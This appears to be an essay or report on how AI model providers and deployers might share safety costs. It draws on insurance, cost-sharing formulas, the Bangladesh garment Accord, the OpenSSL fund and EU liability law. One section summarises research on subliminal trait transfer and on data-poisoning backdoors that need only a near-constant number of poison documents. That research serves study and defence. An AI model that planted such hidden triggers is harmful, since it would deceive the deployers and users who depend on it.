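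Insurers' retreat from AI risks probably makes deployers more willing to pay for safeguards. Suppose a deployer has an expected loss of 50 and its insurer pays 60% of any claim. The deployer bears only 20, so it won't spend 35 on protecting itself unless the insurer offers a discount for doing so. If the insurer excludes AI, the deployer bears the full 50 and has good reason to spend the 35. There is also some evidence that businesses want protection. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies. More than 90% saw a need for cover against generative-AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. But the question was hypothetical and about insurance, and some respondents might prefer compensation to prevention.

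Deployers could also insure each other. Leung and colleagues think a mutual pool is plausible in industries whose members face similar AI risks, if the pool buys outside cover for extreme losses. But a pool whose members all use one model has the same problem as the 250,000 fund, and outside insurers would have the same reason to refuse to cover it. Another option is a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose money when an agreed event occurs, but a provider's outage may be a poor measure of its customers' losses. Leung and colleagues expect a government backstop to come last, if at all.

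A cost-sharing scheme should therefore promise compensation from members' contributions only if it also has outside money. It should also collect money for the safeguard in advance, because a shared failure could leave every contributor short of cash at once.

### When nobody can trace the fault

To calculate the Shapley shares, someone has to know which faults began with which firm, and some research suggests that this may be impossible.

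*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts how Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes became obsessed with cats too, even though the numbers contained no visible reference to cats. If an unsafe habit spread this way, a deployer would have no obvious way to find its source.

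It is less clear how widespread the effect is. Researchers have found it in several families of models, but the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a lighter method of fine-tuning. If that is right, firms that fine-tune in other ways face less risk. OpenAI's models showed the effect, but the company doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so its customers can't easily tell whether they are exposed.

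Deliberate tampering can be just as hard to trace. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular cue. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that an attacker needs roughly the same number of malicious documents to plant one, whatever the size of the training set. A provider with more data therefore has to find about as many bad documents among far more good ones. The largest training set tested was more than 40 times the size of the smallest, but the largest model had 13 billion weights, and the result may not hold for much larger models.

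Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. A backdoor in the medical app could therefore have entered through the provider, the fine-tuner or the app developer's own data. Building the product on both the old and the new model, as a deployer would to measure the retention rate, wouldn't show where the backdoor entered, because a test without the cue would miss it in both versions.

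The designer's chart of the chain may also be missing some links. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. There may be an innocent explanation, but a designer who relied on published partnerships would have treated these models as independent.

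If the firms can at least agree on a range, they may not need to trace each fault. Suppose the provider's training causes a fraction *q* of the faults that the deployers' filters guard against, and a deployer can reduce its filter spending in proportion. The provider's fix is then worth 25*q* to each deployer. If everyone accepts that *q* is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, the Shapley payment could be anything from 10.63 to 15.42. But the provider needs only 10 from each of the three deployers to cover its shortfall of 30, and each deployer gains at least 12.50 from the fix. Any fixed payment between 10 and 12.50 therefore leaves nobody worse off, whatever the true fraction turns out to be. (This calculation is illustrative and assumes that the provider's own penalty comes only from faults it caused.)

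If *q* might be as low as 0.3, the fix may be worth only 7.50 to a deployer, and no fixed payment is safe for both sides. The firms then need better evidence or a cheaper safeguard.

For backdoors, they may not be able to agree on any range. The designer should then divide the documented cost of checking the training data among its known users, as in the runway rule, instead of trying to measure contributions. This requires only a bill and a list of downstream firms. It doesn't charge firms according to what they cause, but neither would a formula based on invented fractions.

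Even the list of users can be uncertain. In the earlier example with a fine-tuner, the travel agency paid nothing for the fine-tuner's testing because it used the provider's model directly. If text written by the fine-tuned model ends up in the provider's next training set, the agency also benefits from that testing. I would still charge it nothing until someone shows that the connection matters, since otherwise almost any firm could be charged for anyone's testing.

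### Attackers who choose their targets

Attackers can adapt to a deployer's precautions, unlike faults such as the invented dose. If one travel agency protects its chatbot against people who try to trick it into giving refunds, those people may try another agency instead.

Simon and Omar (2020), in *Cybersecurity investments in the supply chain*, find that firms that fail to coordinate spend too little on security when attackers don't choose their targets strategically, as in the baggage game. When attackers do, the same firms may spend too little or too much. Overspending is more likely when an attack on one firm does little damage to its partners. Firms probably overspend because each spends partly to send attackers elsewhere, which helps that firm but not the group.

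The running example can show how this might happen. Suppose attackers cause all of the deployers' losses and divide their efforts equally among whichever deployers are unprotected. With no protection, each deployer expects to lose 30, less than the 35 it would cost to protect itself. But if one of them buys protection anyway, perhaps because a customer insists on it, the other two now expect to lose 45 each. The second then buys protection too, which leaves the third facing a loss of 90, so it does the same. The deployers end up paying 105 instead of 90, and none can stop, because it would become the only easy target. (These numbers are also illustrative.)

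A safeguard from the provider avoids this race because it protects all three deployers for a total cost of 60. It saves the four firms 45 compared with the race, and 30 compared with leaving the deployers unprotected. Some attackers may move on to another provider's customers, who have no say in the scheme.

The worst-case belief also has to change. Until now, a deployer planning alone has feared that the other firms would take no precautions. Here it should fear that they are well protected, because attackers would then target it instead. In the example, its cost of acting alone rises from 30 to 35, which makes it more willing to join. The designer can correct for this by estimating each firm's penalty separately for every combination of protected and unprotected firms, though with many deployers that takes a lot of guesswork.

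Kuper, Massacci and colleagues (2020), in *Who Should Pay for Interdependent Risk?*, model a different kind of adaptation. Attackers decide whether to attack an airport at all, according to the likely reward, but are equally likely to end up at any of the airports. The more an airport and its partners spend on security, the less likely an attack on it is to succeed. What counts is the airport's effective spending:

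*xᵢ* + Σ δᵢⱼ*xⱼ*

*xᵢ* is what airport *i* spends, *xⱼ* is what another airport *j* spends, and δᵢⱼ is the fraction of *j*'s spending that also protects *i*. Suppose two identical airports would each spend 100 if neither's spending protected the other. If δ is 0.25, each spends only 80, because 80 + 0.25 × 80 = 100. The attackers face the same defences as they would without the spillover, so just as many attack. The airports use the spillover to save money, much as Tsoy's deployers do when the provider supplies more safety training. Kuper and colleagues' formulas imply that a regulator that minimised the airports' total costs would reduce both the number of attackers and an attack's chance of success by 20%.

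Their study is also relevant to how to charge for a safeguard. They used traffic data for European airports to simulate a flat security levy per passenger, like the €5 to €7 that many countries charge. The levy collected more from passengers at small airports than those airports would have chosen to spend on security. A flat safety charge per token might have the same effect on small deployers if attackers have less to gain from targeting them.

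In another simulation, only the smaller airports became more closely connected, by sharing remotely operated control towers. Almost all the large airports then had to pay several hundred thousand euros more, but some small ones paid more and others less. If a group of small app developers moved to a common gateway, the designer might have to recalculate the shares of firms that had changed nothing.

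*Cyber Risk in Supply Chains* (*Decision Analysis*) models suppliers that each serve several retailers, which is closer to the AI chain. Its attackers divide their effort between breaking in and avoiding detection, and firms don't know how much an attack costs the attacker they face. The paper compares firms that act alone, firms that share information along the chain or with others at the same level, and a central planner. A designer could similarly ask deployers whether they report attacks only to their provider or also to one another. Competing travel agencies may be reluctant to tell one another, even though a trick that works on one agency's chatbot will probably work on another's.

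All these models depend on knowing how strongly the firms' risks are connected, and Kuper and colleagues acknowledge that there is no generally agreed way to measure this. They use flight traffic as a substitute. A designer who has nothing comparable for deployers would do better to leave targeted attacks out of the Shapley calculation and require every member to meet the same minimum security standard, which at least removes the easiest targets within the group.

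### Why shared exposure can favour one upstream fix

Shared exposure also has an advantage, because a single fix can protect everyone. If one fault at the provider threatens all three deployers, removing it prevents the whole expected loss of 150. The expected loss is still 150 if each deployer has a separate fault instead, but the provider's fix prevents none of it. Insurance works best for separate faults and an upstream safeguard for a shared one, so a cost-sharing scheme is often best at handling the risks that insurers most want to exclude.

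Kuper and colleagues' model partly supports this reply. In it, connected airports get the same protection as unconnected ones for less money. But the model's connections spread only the benefits of security, whereas a link between a provider and a deployer can also spread harm.

The main weakness of a single fix is that its failure is shared too. In the base example, the four firms pay 90 with the safeguard and 135 without it. If the safeguard fails after the deployers have dropped their filters, the firms together bear their full expected penalties of 30 + 3 × 50 = 180. With a probability *p* of failure, the scheme costs 90 + 180*p* on average, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is below 25%. (This assumes that the deployers' own filters would have worked perfectly, which is generous to the filters.)

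A successful scheme may also attract attackers. Suppose it costs an attacker 100 to find a way around a safeguard, and each deployer that relies on the safeguard is worth 40 to the attacker. An attack on two deployers would bring in 80, which is less than it costs, but an attack on three would bring in 120. The scheme's designer should therefore expect the chance of failure to rise as more firms join, and should not rely on an estimate made before the scheme existed.

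A cheap backup can make the risk easier to accept. Suppose each deployer keeps a simple check that costs 3 and would halve its losses if the safeguard failed. If *p* is the chance of failure, the average cost becomes 99 + 105*p*. The checks pay for themselves if *p* is above 12%, and the scheme is now worthwhile up to about 34%. However, the checks have to catch mistakes that the safeguard misses. A rule that flags any dose above a fixed limit might do that better than a second language model.

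## Learning from schemes in which firms already share safety costs

Companies in other industries have shared the cost of making their suppliers safer. After a building full of garment factories collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, two groups of clothing brands paid for safety inspections at the factories they bought from. A year later, technology companies jointly funded the upkeep of free software after a flaw called Heartbleed exposed much of the web. In both cases, firms paid to reduce a risk that began with their suppliers, as deployers would in a cost-sharing scheme for AI.

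### Disasters came first

Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh, housed five factories that supplied brands such as Benetton, Primark and Walmart. On April 23, 2013, workers noticed deep cracks in its walls and pillars. *Five Years After Rana Plaza* (Barrett, Baumann-Pauly and Gu, 2018) recounts that managers ordered the workers back the next morning, when the building collapsed and killed 1,134 people.

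Fires and collapses had already killed more than 500 Bangladeshi garment workers between 2005 and 2012. An agreement to make factories safer existed, but *Firm participation in voluntary regulatory initiatives* (Ahlquist and Mosley, 2021) reports that only two companies had signed it. Within weeks of the collapse, unions and brands used it as the basis for the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Forty brands signed at the start, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. A smaller group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, objected to legal liability under the Accord and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead.

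The software scheme began in much the same way. OpenSSL is a free program that encrypts web traffic. In 2014, it protected about two-thirds of websites, but its developers received only about $2,000 a year in donations, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Major tech companies back 'Heartbleed' prevention measure*. After the flaw in OpenSSL became public, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports shared software, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to raise money for neglected projects. In *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry’s collective response*, the foundation promised to replace appeals after each crisis with regular reviews of what the most important projects needed.

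The disasters probably raised the penalty each firm expected to face, since customers and journalists could now connect its name with the damage, but neither disaster increased the underlying risk. Two cases can't show that a disaster is necessary for such a scheme to start, and schemes that never started leave few records. But a designer of an AI scheme might do well to draft an agreement before it is needed, since the garment unions had one ready when the brands became willing to sign.

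### Simple formulas, and why nobody used the Shapley value

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) set each brand's contribution in proportion to the volume of clothing it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. Later versions used fee bands based on the value of a brand's orders and the number of factories it bought from. The table shows the fees for six invented brands under the bands that the International Accord (2023) published for the year starting in September 2021.

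| Annual orders from Bangladesh | Factories used | Annual fee | Fee as a share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 3 | $946 | 0.19% |
| $5 million | 8 | $4,730 | 0.09% |
| $30 million | 20 | $24,122 | 0.08% |
| $120 million | 50 | $113,514 | 0.09% |
| $600 million | Any number | $350,000 | 0.06% |
| $2 billion | Any number | $350,000 | 0.02% |

Medium-sized brands pay a little under 0.1% of the value of their orders. The very largest pay a much lower rate because the fee stops rising at $500 million of orders. Brands that use more factories also pay more, presumably because each factory needs its own inspection. A brand with $100 million to $250 million of orders paid about $76,000 if it used fewer than 25 factories and about $166,000 if it used 76 or more.

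The scheme now also covers Pakistan. According to the International Accord's *Information Pack for Brands and Retailers* (2026), a brand pays between $1,000 and $250,000 a year for the Bangladesh programme, between $2,750 and $203,500 for the Pakistan programme, and between $250 and $100,000 for the central secretariat. The secretariat's top fee for 2025 was lower, at $55,000 (International Accord, 2024). The secretariat's fee depends on orders from both countries, so a brand can't reduce it by signing up for only one.

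The rival Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety had five fee tiers. Under its *Members Agreement*, a company with more than $250 million in exports from Bangladesh paid $1 million a year, and one with less than $25 million paid at most $62,500. Broad tiers are easy to understand, but they produce large jumps in fees. A member whose exports rose from $99 million to $101 million would have owed an extra $300,000 a year.

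The Core Infrastructure Initiative asked every company for the same amount. eWeek reported that each promised $100,000 a year for three years and received a seat on the committee that would help choose which projects to fund.

Other schemes charge firms by size. Better Work, run jointly by the International Labour Organization and the International Finance Corporation, charges garment factories by number of workers. In Bangladesh in 2026, a factory with 100 workers pays $3,360, or $33.60 per worker, while one with 5,000 pays $6,990, or about $1.40 per worker. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove images of child sexual abuse from the internet, also scales its members' fees to their size.

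None of these formulas is the Shapley value, although for factory inspections it would have been easy to calculate. Every brand that buys from a factory needs somebody to inspect it, so the Shapley value splits the cost of each inspection equally among the brands that use that factory, just as planes split the cost of a stretch of runway. Suppose an inspection costs 6. Brand A orders $40 million of clothing from three factories, and brand B orders $60 million from one of the same three. (These numbers are illustrative.)

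| | Cost of inspecting its factories alone | Shapley value | Split by orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand A | 18 | 15 | 7.20 |
| Brand B | 6 | 3 | 10.80 |
| Total | 24 | 18 | 18 |

If the brands split the scheme's cost by orders, brand B pays 10.80, although it could inspect its only factory alone for 6, so the split is not in the core. Real brands in B's position may have stayed in anyway because they valued membership or because the amounts were small compared with their business.

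The organisers had the data for a Shapley calculation, since the 2013 agreement required every brand to provide a list of its factories. But the same agreement kept secret which brand used which factory, so no brand could have checked a bill calculated that way. To check a fee based on bands, a brand needs to know only its own orders and number of factories. Deployers have the same difficulty checking Shapley shares that depend on competitors' costs, and bands based on each deployer's spending on the model would avoid it.

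When every contributor needs the same safeguard, the runway rule gives equal shares, so the flat fee for shared software is closer to the Shapley value than it may seem. A flat fee is reasonable for a dozen very large companies, but $100,000 a year would exclude almost every small firm.

With a fee of 0.1%, such a scheme would raise $10 million a year if deployers spent $10 billion a year with an AI provider. A deployer that spent $1 million on the model would pay $1,000, probably less than it would cost to argue about its share. The fund could pay for a good deal of independent testing, but hardly for rebuilding a research environment or delaying a large model. If contributions were large enough to finance those, firms would have more reason to insist on a formula that reflects their costs.

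### Who joined, who waited and who stayed out

The Accord grew from 40 brands to 220 by July 2015. Renewing it in 2018 was harder. Ahlquist and Mosley report that only 60 brands had signed the extension by January of that year, when a group of investors publicly urged the rest to join. Barrett and colleagues counted 125 by April, with unions pressing the others to follow. By March 2019, 192 had signed. Most brands returned, but the delay suggests many would have been content to let others continue without them.

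Ahlquist and Mosley used American customs records to identify 1,356 companies that imported clothing or similar goods from Bangladesh. Only 52 of them belonged to the Accord, the Alliance or both, directly or through a parent company. The others included wholesalers and logistics firms that most shoppers have never heard of.

The odds of joining one of the two schemes were six to seven times as high for brands and retailers as for other importers, after controlling for import volume and head office location. Being publicly traded made a similar difference. Companies that imported more were also more likely to join, while American companies were much less likely than others to sign the Accord. Some importers hide their names in customs records, so the true number of members is probably higher, and other differences between the firms could explain the results. Still, the pattern fits Ahlquist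 and Mosley's proposed explanation that firms join mainly to protect their reputations.

A similar split seems likely among AI deployers. A travel agency whose name appears on its chatbot has more to lose from bad advice than a company that uses the same model to sort invoices. Both might benefit from a safer model, but probably only the agency would join a scheme that relied on public pressure.

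The Alliance tried to stop members from leaving early. A member that resigned within two years owed the rest of its five years of contributions. For example, a company in the second tier that joined at the start and left after 18 months would already have paid $1.35 million and would owe another $2.03 million. A member that left later owed one extra year's fee. The Alliance would publicly announce the departure in either case. A company that stopped buying clothes from Bangladesh could leave without the exit fee, although it still owed at least its first two years of contributions. A member that had voted against an increase in contributions could also leave without the fee.

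These terms remove most of the reward for leaving once the other members have committed. They don't address firms that never join, and may deter some from joining. The Alliance had 29 members, but its smaller size probably also reflects its later start and narrower appeal outside North America.

The software fund could not exclude anyone, because OpenSSL is free to use. A dozen companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, each promised $300,000. Five more companies, among them Bloomberg and Huawei, joined a month later (Linux Foundation, 2014). By 2015, the fund had about $5.5 million in commitments over three years (eWeek, 2015). Nearly every other business with a website benefited without paying, as theory predicts when firms are this unequal. The large companies could tolerate this free-riding because the amounts were trivial to them and they had a say in which projects received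 the money.

### The brands paid for inspections and the factories paid for repairs

The garment brands' contributions paid for inspectors, training and administration. Repairs were a separate and much larger expense, which Accord staff put at about $250,000 per factory on average. Barrett and colleagues estimate that factories covered by the two schemes had spent roughly $900 million on safety by 2018. This figure is very rough, because about two-thirds of it is extrapolated from the Alliance's factories to the Accord's. The Alliance hoped to collect $50 million from its members over five years, while its factories spent an estimated $250 million to $300 million.

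The Accord required brands to offer terms that made the repairs financially feasible, but let them choose how. A brand could lend money, order more clothes, invest jointly with the factory or pay for the repairs. C&A, a European retailer, paid directly at two suppliers and gave others better terms. By 2018, its suppliers had fixed 92% of their safety problems, compared with 85% across the Accord. In most cases, though, factories found the money themselves. The Accord arranged financial help from brands at only about 100 factories. Walmart offered $50 million in loan guarantees, but its suppliers borrowed locally instead.

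Over the same period, the price of men's cotton trousers from Bangladesh fell by 13%, and factories' average profit margin fell from 6.6% in 2012 to 6% in 2016. Other market conditions may explain both changes, but a brand could pay its safety fee and recover the money by paying less for each pair of trousers. Anyone designing a cost-sharing scheme therefore has to consider the contribution together with the main price. An AI deployer could similarly recover its contribution by negotiating a lower access fee with the model provider.

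Unions could enforce the Accord through binding arbitration, and in 2016 they brought cases against two global brands that they accused of failing to get hazards fixed. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2 million for safety improvements at its suppliers' factories and $300,000 to a union fund. The total was several times the maximum annual contribution, which suggests that a brand can be made to pay much more through legal liability than through a membership fee.

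The brands' strongest leverage was the threat to stop buying. If a factory refused to make repairs, its customers in the scheme had to warn it and eventually drop it. By 2018, the Accord had cut off 96 factories and the Alliance 168. The threat worked because a few hundred brands bought from a couple of thousand factories, many of which depended on those brands for most of their business.

Only a few AI deployers buy enough to make such a threat credible. Without them, it would be hard to copy the garment industry's method, in which buyers pay for inspections and make suppliers pay for repairs.

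The software fund is the better precedent for paying a supplier directly. It paid the maintainers of OpenSSL and two other widely used programs, the Network Time Protocol and OpenSSH. But OpenSSL's developers gave their software away, so they had no customers to charge for better security, whereas AI providers already recover part of the cost of their safeguards through access fees.

### Repairs are well documented, but reductions in harm less so

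The Accord's inspectors initially found more than 130,000 safety problems in about 2,000 factories, 97% of which had no safe way out in a fire. By 2018, factories had fixed 85% of the problems, but only 127 factories, or 8%, had fixed every problem on their original list. Factories made the cheap repairs first. Of those with lockable exit gates, 96% had removed them, while only 41% of those without adequate fire detection and alarms had installed suitable ones.

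The work is still going on. The *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) from the RMG Sustainability Council, the Bangladeshi body that now carries out the inspections, covers 156,325 safety problems at 1,773 factories up to June 30, 2026. Inspectors have confirmed repairs to 81% of them. That share is slightly lower than in 2018, but the council has changed how it calculates progress, and more than 60,000 of the problems were found after a factory's first inspection. Factories develop new faults as they age and expand. Contributors to an AI safeguard should likewise expect to keep paying, because each new model will need new work.

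Factories outside the schemes made much less progress. In early 2018, only 14% of the 754 factories under active government supervision had completed more than half of their repairs. By then, 43% of the Accord's active factories had completed more than 90% of theirs. This comparison somewhat overstates the Accord's effect, because large Western brands tend to buy from better-run factories. Thousands of smaller subcontractors had no effective supervision. Barrett and colleagues visited one whose owner had bought detailed plans for a fire-safety system but installed none of the equipment.

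Evidence on accidents is encouraging but weaker. Barrett and colleagues count 17 accidents in 2013 that killed at least five people or injured at least ten, and between two and five a year from 2014 to 2017. Total recorded accidents did not fall in the same way, ranging from 20 to 38 a year over the whole period. Better exits and fire doors could explain this pattern, since they make a fire less deadly without preventing it. But 2013 was an exceptionally bad year, so some improvement was likely anyway.

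NYU Stern's *Research on worker safety at factories in Bangladesh* (2019) quotes a Guardian report that deaths fell from about 71 a year to 17 after the Accord began. Rare disasters dominate such averages. Barrett and colleagues describe three that killed more than 30 people in the nine years up to 2013, and none in the next four. Even at the earlier rate, four years without such a disaster would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The Accord probably saved lives, given how many dangerous buildings its inspectors emptied or reinforced, but the death figures alone can't show how many.

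A scheme can also miss hazards that its rules don't cover. In July 2017, a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory covered by the Accord, and killed 13 workers. At the time, the Accord checked whether a wall separated the boiler from the workers but did not inspect the boiler itself. The programme now inspects boilers.

The most rigorous study, *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024), tested one part of the Alliance's work. Boudreau worked with Alliance members to enforce a law requiring factories to have safety committees of workers and managers. The trial randomly assigned 41 factories to receive this support in 2017, while 43 others waited. According to J-PAL's summary, *Foreign multinational enforcement of local workplace safety laws in Bangladesh*, 56% of the factories in the programme had assessed their safety risks towards its end, compared with 15% of the others.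 Some measures of safety improved, mainly in well-managed factories, with no meaningful effect on productivity, employment or wages. Job satisfaction fell slightly, mainly in poorly managed factories.

The trial shows that pressure from customers can change what a supplier does. It did not test the funding formula or the building repairs, and with 84 factories it was unlikely to detect a change in how often rare disasters happen. Bossavie, Cho and Heath compare the garment industry with a combination of other Bangladeshi industries in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*. They find that working conditions improved after the collapse, while women's wage gains were short-lived. Their estimates combine the effects of the brands' schemes with those of everything else that changed for garment workers at the time, including new laws and public attention.

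The software fund's clearest results are the money it raised and the projects it supported. The $5.5 million was a large improvement on a few thousand dollars in donations, but the harm it prevented is hard to measure because a flaw that developers fix early usually leaves no victims to count. The fund also could not cover every important project. In December 2021, after the Linux Foundation had moved this work to a larger body, the Open Source Security Foundation, a severe flaw emerged in Log4j, another free component used all over the world.

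### The nearest cases in AI

AI model providers have also set up a shared safety fund, but it supports independent research on the safety of advanced models. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The money came from those four companies and several philanthropic donors. Deployers can use the research whether or not they contribute.

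ROOST, a non-profit launched in February 2025 with more than $27 million in funding, has a broader group of backers, including online platforms such as Discord and Roblox as well as OpenAI and Google. It develops free tools that platforms can use to find and remove harmful material. Some firms that use other companies' AI models may therefore be helping to pay for shared safety work. But each platform runs the tools itself, much as a deployer runs its own filter, and the money doesn't go towards making a provider's model safer.

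Neither fund asks deployers to pay for a provider's own safeguards. The garment schemes suggest a smaller first step, in which deployers share the cost of independent tests of the model they all use. A fee of about 0.1% of their spending might be enough, and the results would help each deployer decide how much of its own protection to keep. Whether the provider then fixed any faults the tests found would depend on how much business it stood to lose or what it had already promised to do.

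## Setting the terms through contracts, liability and verification

Laws and contracts largely determine what each firm stands to lose from a fault. These losses are inputs to the cost game, so a change in the law can create or remove the case for a cost-sharing scheme.

Suppose a change in the law cuts each deployer's expected penalty in the running example from 50 to 15. The four firms then lose 30 + 3 × 15 = 75 a year if they do nothing, while the safeguard and the deployers' own precautions still cost 90. They won't fund the safeguard, even if it would spare the public a loss of 500. For them to break even on funding it, the law would have to make them bear another 15 of the harm between them, whether it puts 5 on each deployer or all 15 on the provider.

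Raising the provider's penalty can also make a scheme unnecessary. If the penalty rises from 30 to 70, the provider saves 10 by paying for the safeguard itself, and deployers that can see this have no reason to contribute. A smaller increase makes a scheme easier to organise. With a penalty of 50, the provider would lose only 10 by paying for the safeguard. Any one deployer could cover that loss and still save money, because it would no longer need a filter costing 25.

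### What the EU's AI Act requires between firms

The AI Act requires firms to share information along the AI supply chain. Under the Act, a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name is a "provider", which would include the developer of the medical app. This section uses "seller" for such a company to avoid confusion with model providers.

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on a seller's duties if it puts its name on a high-risk system (such as one that screens job applicants), substantially modifies such a system, or uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose. The original seller must then supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

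Firms that supply models or tools for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's seller on the information, access and other help they will provide. Free, open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. The article doesn't set a price for this help, so a deployer and its model provider could agree to share costs in the same contract.

A seller may not know every firm further up the chain. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, recommends that it deal with its direct suppliers, which would collect what they need from their own. Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. That would protect a small web service that has no idea a hiring tool relies on it. But it could also let a large model provider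 leave its customers to manage alone, unless it had marketed the model for such uses or knowingly accepted them. (The series in which the paper appeared had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.)

These duties don't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that amendments in July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

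The travel agency's chatbot is probably not high-risk, so the agency would get only the general documentation that a model provider owes every firm building on its model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes the model's intended tasks, technical specifications and information about its training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them against attack, reduce risks to the public and protect them from theft. The Commission has been able to fine providers over these duties since August 2, 2026. A cost-sharing scheme should exclude legally required work, because the provider has to do it anyway.

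Most firms that fine-tune a model fall outside the EU's rules for model providers. The European Commission treats a firm that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Even then, the firm has to document only its own changes. According to the law firm Freshfields, a firm that can't estimate the original computing should use a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. By a common rule of thumb, fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 100 million tokens of medical text takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, nearly 7,000 times less than that threshold.

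The amount of computing used to fine-tune a model is a poor guide to how much safety is lost. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to make most of a model's answers to dangerous requests unsafe. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that these smaller modifications comply. The provider and fine-tuner therefore have to agree in their contract who will retest the model.

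Deployers that co-fund a safeguard should also avoid becoming legally responsible for the model. According to Freshfields, when several firms develop a model for a consortium, the model's legal provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium. Buying a defined service from the existing provider therefore looks safer than jointly commissioning a new model.

### Who pays when an AI product injures someone

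The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), bears more directly on the penalties in the cost game. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

If the medical app gives a made-up dose that injures a patient, the app's developer is liable even if the fault was in the model, because the developer chose to build the model into its product. The model's provider is also liable, as the maker of a defective component. A model that stays on the provider's servers probably still counts as a component, since the definition includes digital services that a product needs to function.

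The patient can claim the full amount from either firm, which can then try to recover part of it from the other under national law. If the award is 100 and a court considers the provider responsible for 70, the developer might pay the patient 100 and recover 70 from the provider. But if their contract caps the provider's liability at 20, and national law respects the cap, the developer recovers only 20 and bears 80. No contract can reduce what the patient may claim, so if the developer goes bankrupt, the provider may have to pay all 100.

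Each firm's expected penalty should therefore be what it would still bear after these claims between firms. Three exceptions can change the result:

- The maker of a component is not liable if the fault lies in the product's design or in the instructions the component's maker received. A provider might use this defence if the app developer had told the model never to leave a dose blank.
- A small software supplier can agree with its customer that the customer won't seek to recover its losses. This could protect a small fine-tuner, at the app developer's expense.
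- The directive excludes free, open-source software supplied outside any business. An app developer that uses a volunteer's model may have nobody to claim from.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises that it doesn't cover purely financial losses. In October, JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear any losses if they gave their login details to an AI agent. The directive also doesn't normally cover the travel agency's bad advice about a cancelled booking. The new rules may therefore make medical deployers more willing to pay for safeguards without affecting the agency.

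The directive also complicates keeping non-payers on the old model. A product isn't defective merely because a better version exists, which helps a provider that charges extra for safety. But a firm that still controls its software can be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep it safe. A provider could probably reserve an optional improvement for contributors, but it would take a serious risk by withholding a fix for a known and dangerous fault.

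When the technical evidence is too complex, a court can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows this is likely. This helps patients when nobody can trace a fault to its source. The firms still have to divide the damages between them, and agreeing on shares in advance would spare them a difficult argument.

The new rules will take effect at different times across Europe because each country has to pass its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had done so by about August 2026: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Private parties generally can't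 sue each other under an EU directive until national law implements it, so injured people in late countries may have to rely on the old rules until then.

The Commission also proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022, but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026, while centre-right members opposed further regulation. A designer shouldn't count on such a law when estimating penalties.

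### American courts and state laws

In the United States, product liability is mostly a matter of state law, and courts are still working out how it applies to AI. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) reviews four cases in which courts refused to let technology companies escape responsibility. In one, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the court treated an entire chatbot as a product.

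Another case, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns software that screens job applicants. The ruling of July 2024 only allowed a claim to go ahead, although Hilbert describes it as a finding of liability. The claim was that the software's vendor had acted as the employers' agent (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). If the claim succeeds, a firm further up the chain could be liable for decisions made on its customers' behalf.

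The closest case to the travel agency's is Canada's *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A deployer should assume that it will be responsible to its customers for what its chatbot tells them, wherever the fault began.

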